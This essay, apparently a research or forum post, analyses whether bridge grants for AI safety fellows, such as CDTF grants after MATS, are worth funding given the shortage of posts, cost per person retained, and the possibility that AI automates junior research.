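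Grants also affect who can afford to stay. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written by someone who had spent about seven months of 2025 mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, advises others in that position to start useful work without waiting for approval. The advice is only for people with a sufficient financial safety net, but a grant gives everyone else the same option. Without grants, the people who hold out for a safety job will tend to be those with savings or a well-paid partner, who are not necessarily the best researchers. Grants can therefore improve the selection of people for safety jobs even if the number of jobs is fixed.

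Coefficient Giving's profiles of CDTF recipients include one such case. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology start-up, received a grant for three to six months while moving into technical AI safety. He planned to work through introductory projects, but dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. He built a test of how well AI agents can use specialist software to design proteins, and got a full-time job at SecureBio. Cai estimates that without the grant he would have made the move several months later.

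Coefficient Giving chose this story, and all four of the recipients it profiles went on to relevant work, so the profiles can't show how often grants fail. Cai also came from a start-up, not a fellowship. His estimate is still interesting because it is modest. On his account, the grant gave the field several extra months of his work, which is worth having but much less than a career. He doesn't say that he would have given up without the grant.

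A grant can also give a fellow time to turn a draft into a publication, and many fellows on the spring 2024 MATS extension did publish. But a paper may help less with hiring than fellows expect. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, was far more informative than credentials, interviews or publications. A fellow who spends a grant working alone may end up with a good paper and nobody new to vouch for them. A grant probably helps more if the mentor stays involved.

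After two years in the job, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy made a broader case for spending on talent. Employers regularly asked the grantmaker to suggest people who could work on hard AI safety problems, and the list was often shorter than the grantmaker would have liked. Many capable people couldn't get into the field because they lacked training, contacts and knowledge of it. Three months' pay is little compared with the value of a changed career, and those who benefit often go on to train others. However, the grantmaker was arguing for more fellowships, not for grants to people who had already finished one. If employers reject fellows for lack of training, a bridge grant helps only if the fellow keeps learning.

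### Too few posts

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. By one 2025 estimate, self-described AI safety organisations had only about 1,100 full-time staff, although that probably leaves out a few thousand people doing similar work elsewhere. Some fellows don't need a new job because they return to a degree or go straight into a second fellowship. Even so, the field is training people very quickly for its size.

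More money for salaries would not be enough to employ them all. Each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality drops, as MATS heard in its interviews, and an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm the senior staff it has. Employers therefore choose people who need little supervision, which rules out many new fellows. The limit here is the field's absorptive capacity, meaning the number of new people that its organisations can hire, supervise and use well. (Some larger organisations had room for more people but could not get approval for the posts.)

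In the 2026 interview study of people moving into AI safety, one organisation reported 670 applications for a special projects position. That figure probably overstates the competition, because recruiters complained about AI-generated applications and CVs tailored too closely to the advert to be genuine. But one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to advance immediately, so hiring one of them would leave at least 19 apparently good candidates still looking for a job.

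A bridge grant lets those 19 wait longer but doesn't create jobs for them. Longer waits raise the total cost of grants because more people are on them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people enter the queue each year and each spends three months on a grant before finding a job or giving up. At any moment, 250 people are waiting. If the average wait rises to six months, 500 people are waiting.

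| Average wait | People waiting | Yearly cost at $6,000 a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 250 | $18 million |
| 6 months | 500 | $36 million |

If the number of jobs stays the same, the extra $18 million produces no extra hires. Actual spending is probably much lower than either figure, judging by CDTF's roughly $2.2 million a year.

Now suppose employers hire 700 of the 1,000 each year. However generous the grants are, the other 300 must eventually leave or the queue will grow by 300 people every year. Grants can change which 300 leave and how long they wait first. For someone who could have earned an industry salary, six months is a long time to spend preparing for a job they don't get.

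Grants could also hide the shortage. The 78% figure for MATS alumni, for example, includes independent researchers, some of whom wanted a job. If fellowships can report high retention partly because grants support their alumni, they have less reason to limit cohort sizes, and funders have less reason to pay for senior staff. One forum commenter describes part of the field as a "gig economy" and suspects many who stay are moving between temporary positions. This is plausible, but the published surveys don't follow individuals long enough to test it.

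The main reply is that not every candidate suits every post. Employers in the 2026 interviews left some posts open for months despite hundreds of applications. The organisers of a 2026 programme for generalists, who run projects and organisations instead of doing research, said that research adverts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other adverts may attract between none and five. They were promoting their own programme and relied partly on anecdotes, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also lists operations posts among the hardest to fill. The queue is therefore probably long for research jobs, which most fellowships prepare people for, and much shorter for other jobs.

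A grant could help a fellow move to a role with less competition. Research managers are particularly hard to find, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and a good one does not have to be a great researcher. Nearly half of the vacancies at AI companies on one job board called for information security skills. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety, and some got the job early in their careers. A former fellow could spend four months studying security or running a trial project for a small organisation. But many of the hardest posts to fill, such as head of operations, require years of experience, which a fellow cannot gain during a short grant.

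Fellows can also use the time to found an organisation, which may eventually create jobs for others in the queue. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations, and Apollo Research came out of the programme. But a new organisation also needs experienced staff, so at first it competes for the same few supervisors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

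### What it costs to keep one person

Even if a grant creates no post, it may be worth making if it keeps an unusually good person in the field. One way to compare grants is by their cost per person retained:

cost per person retained = grant ÷ (chance of staying with the grant − chance of staying without it)

If a hypothetical $30,000 grant raises a fellow's chance of staying in the field from 70% to 80%, the cost per additional person retained is $30,000 ÷ 0.1, or $300,000. On average, out of every ten people funded, seven would have stayed anyway, one stays because of the grant, and two leave despite it. If the grant instead raises the chance from 40% to 80%, the cost falls to $75,000.

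In both cases, 80% of recipients stay, but the funder pays $75,000 for each extra person in one case and $300,000 in the other. A high retention rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the grants are good value.

The calculation supports Coefficient Giving's preference for people who can't find enough money elsewhere, since someone with excellent references and savings will probably find a job without help. But need alone doesn't justify a grant, because someone whose project went badly may leave the field even after five months of support. The best candidates are fellows with strong references who can't pay next month's rent, or who have a job offer but can't start for three months.

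The formula leaves out the value of starting work sooner. If Cai would have moved into the field anyway, his grant did not change his chance of staying, so the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost per person retained. But the grant still let him start sooner. If a $30,000 grant lets someone start four months sooner, the funder pays $7,500 for each extra month of work, not counting the salary the employer pays.

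The formula also counts every person retained as a gain for the field. If someone else would have filled the recipient's job, the field gains only the difference in ability between the two, which may be nothing. This is a serious problem for grants to people seeking junior research jobs, which attract many applicants. It matters much less for someone with a scarce skill, whose job might otherwise have stayed empty.

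### Longer grants or more employers

Some critics blame short grants with no promise of renewal. In an online discussion before Open Philanthropy changed its name, one person argued that grantmakers should give money much more freely to talented young researchers, who would be less productive in large non-profits. A former MATS fellow disagreed, saying that funders had already made many early-career grants, including some to others who were at MATS at the same time, and that relatively little seemed to have come of the work.

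Another participant replied that most of those grants had not been a proper test. This person argued that people looking for new approaches need at least two years, few required outputs, and occasional mentoring from an experienced researcher who can judge how their thinking develops. The former fellow agreed that this would be a great programme, but considered it different from the grants funders had already tried. It would take less of a mentor's time than ordinary supervision.

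A CDTF staff member who joined the discussion defended grants of less than a year by saying that recipients know the terms when they accept, and guessed that most find paid positions within a year. A critic of Open Philanthropy thought that career changes usually take longer, and advised people to negotiate two or three years of funding, or find another funder to step in, before making a big change. Coefficient Giving could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how long recipients take to find work.

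Longer grants are an expensive way to keep people in the field. Two years at $6,000 a month costs $144,000. Even if that raised the chance of staying from 40% to 100%, it would cost $240,000 per person retained, compared with $75,000 for the $30,000 grant that raised it from 40% to 80%. Funding someone for two years makes more sense when their research takes that long and no employer will pay for it. A fellow who is mainly looking for a job could instead get a two-month renewal if an employer takes longer than expected to decide.

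A job provides colleagues and supervision as well as an income, but somebody has to create it. The field has many programmes for finding and training people but far fewer for starting organisations, and EA Funds aims its Transformative AI Fund at this gap. It believes more people would try to found something if trying cost them less, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project goes ahead.

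That is less than the $30,000 bridge grant in the examples, and a pilot that grew into an organisation with five staff would do far more to shorten the queue. Most pilots won't grow that much, and EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to produce modest results or none. EA Funds was also asking donors for money when it made this argument, but it is right that giving more people time to apply for the same jobs cannot increase the number of jobs.

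The two kinds of grant may work best together. EA Funds expects much more philanthropic money as AI makes people rich, and cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in additional intended giving. If even a small part of that soon pays for new safety organisations, a bridge grant could keep a fellow available for a job that does not exist yet. But the fellow may wait a long time if the money arrives before there are organisations that can use it.

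AI may reduce the number of junior research posts in the meantime. Employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, although AI companies still wanted people who could run experiments quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception in AI models. Their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers tackled, and the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Unlike the agents, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues still see a role for people in choosing the tests and refining the methods.

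Research without a reliable test is harder to hand over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes in automated research will probably be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Anthropic opened a residency in autumn 2026 for professors, technical founders and senior engineers because it increasingly values the ability to judge which research is worth doing. But it also credits its existing fellowship, in which Chen took part, with showing how quickly new researchers can contribute. A former fellow with a six-month grant would be wise to spend some of it learning to choose problems and check the work of AI agents, since experience running routine experiments may soon count for less.
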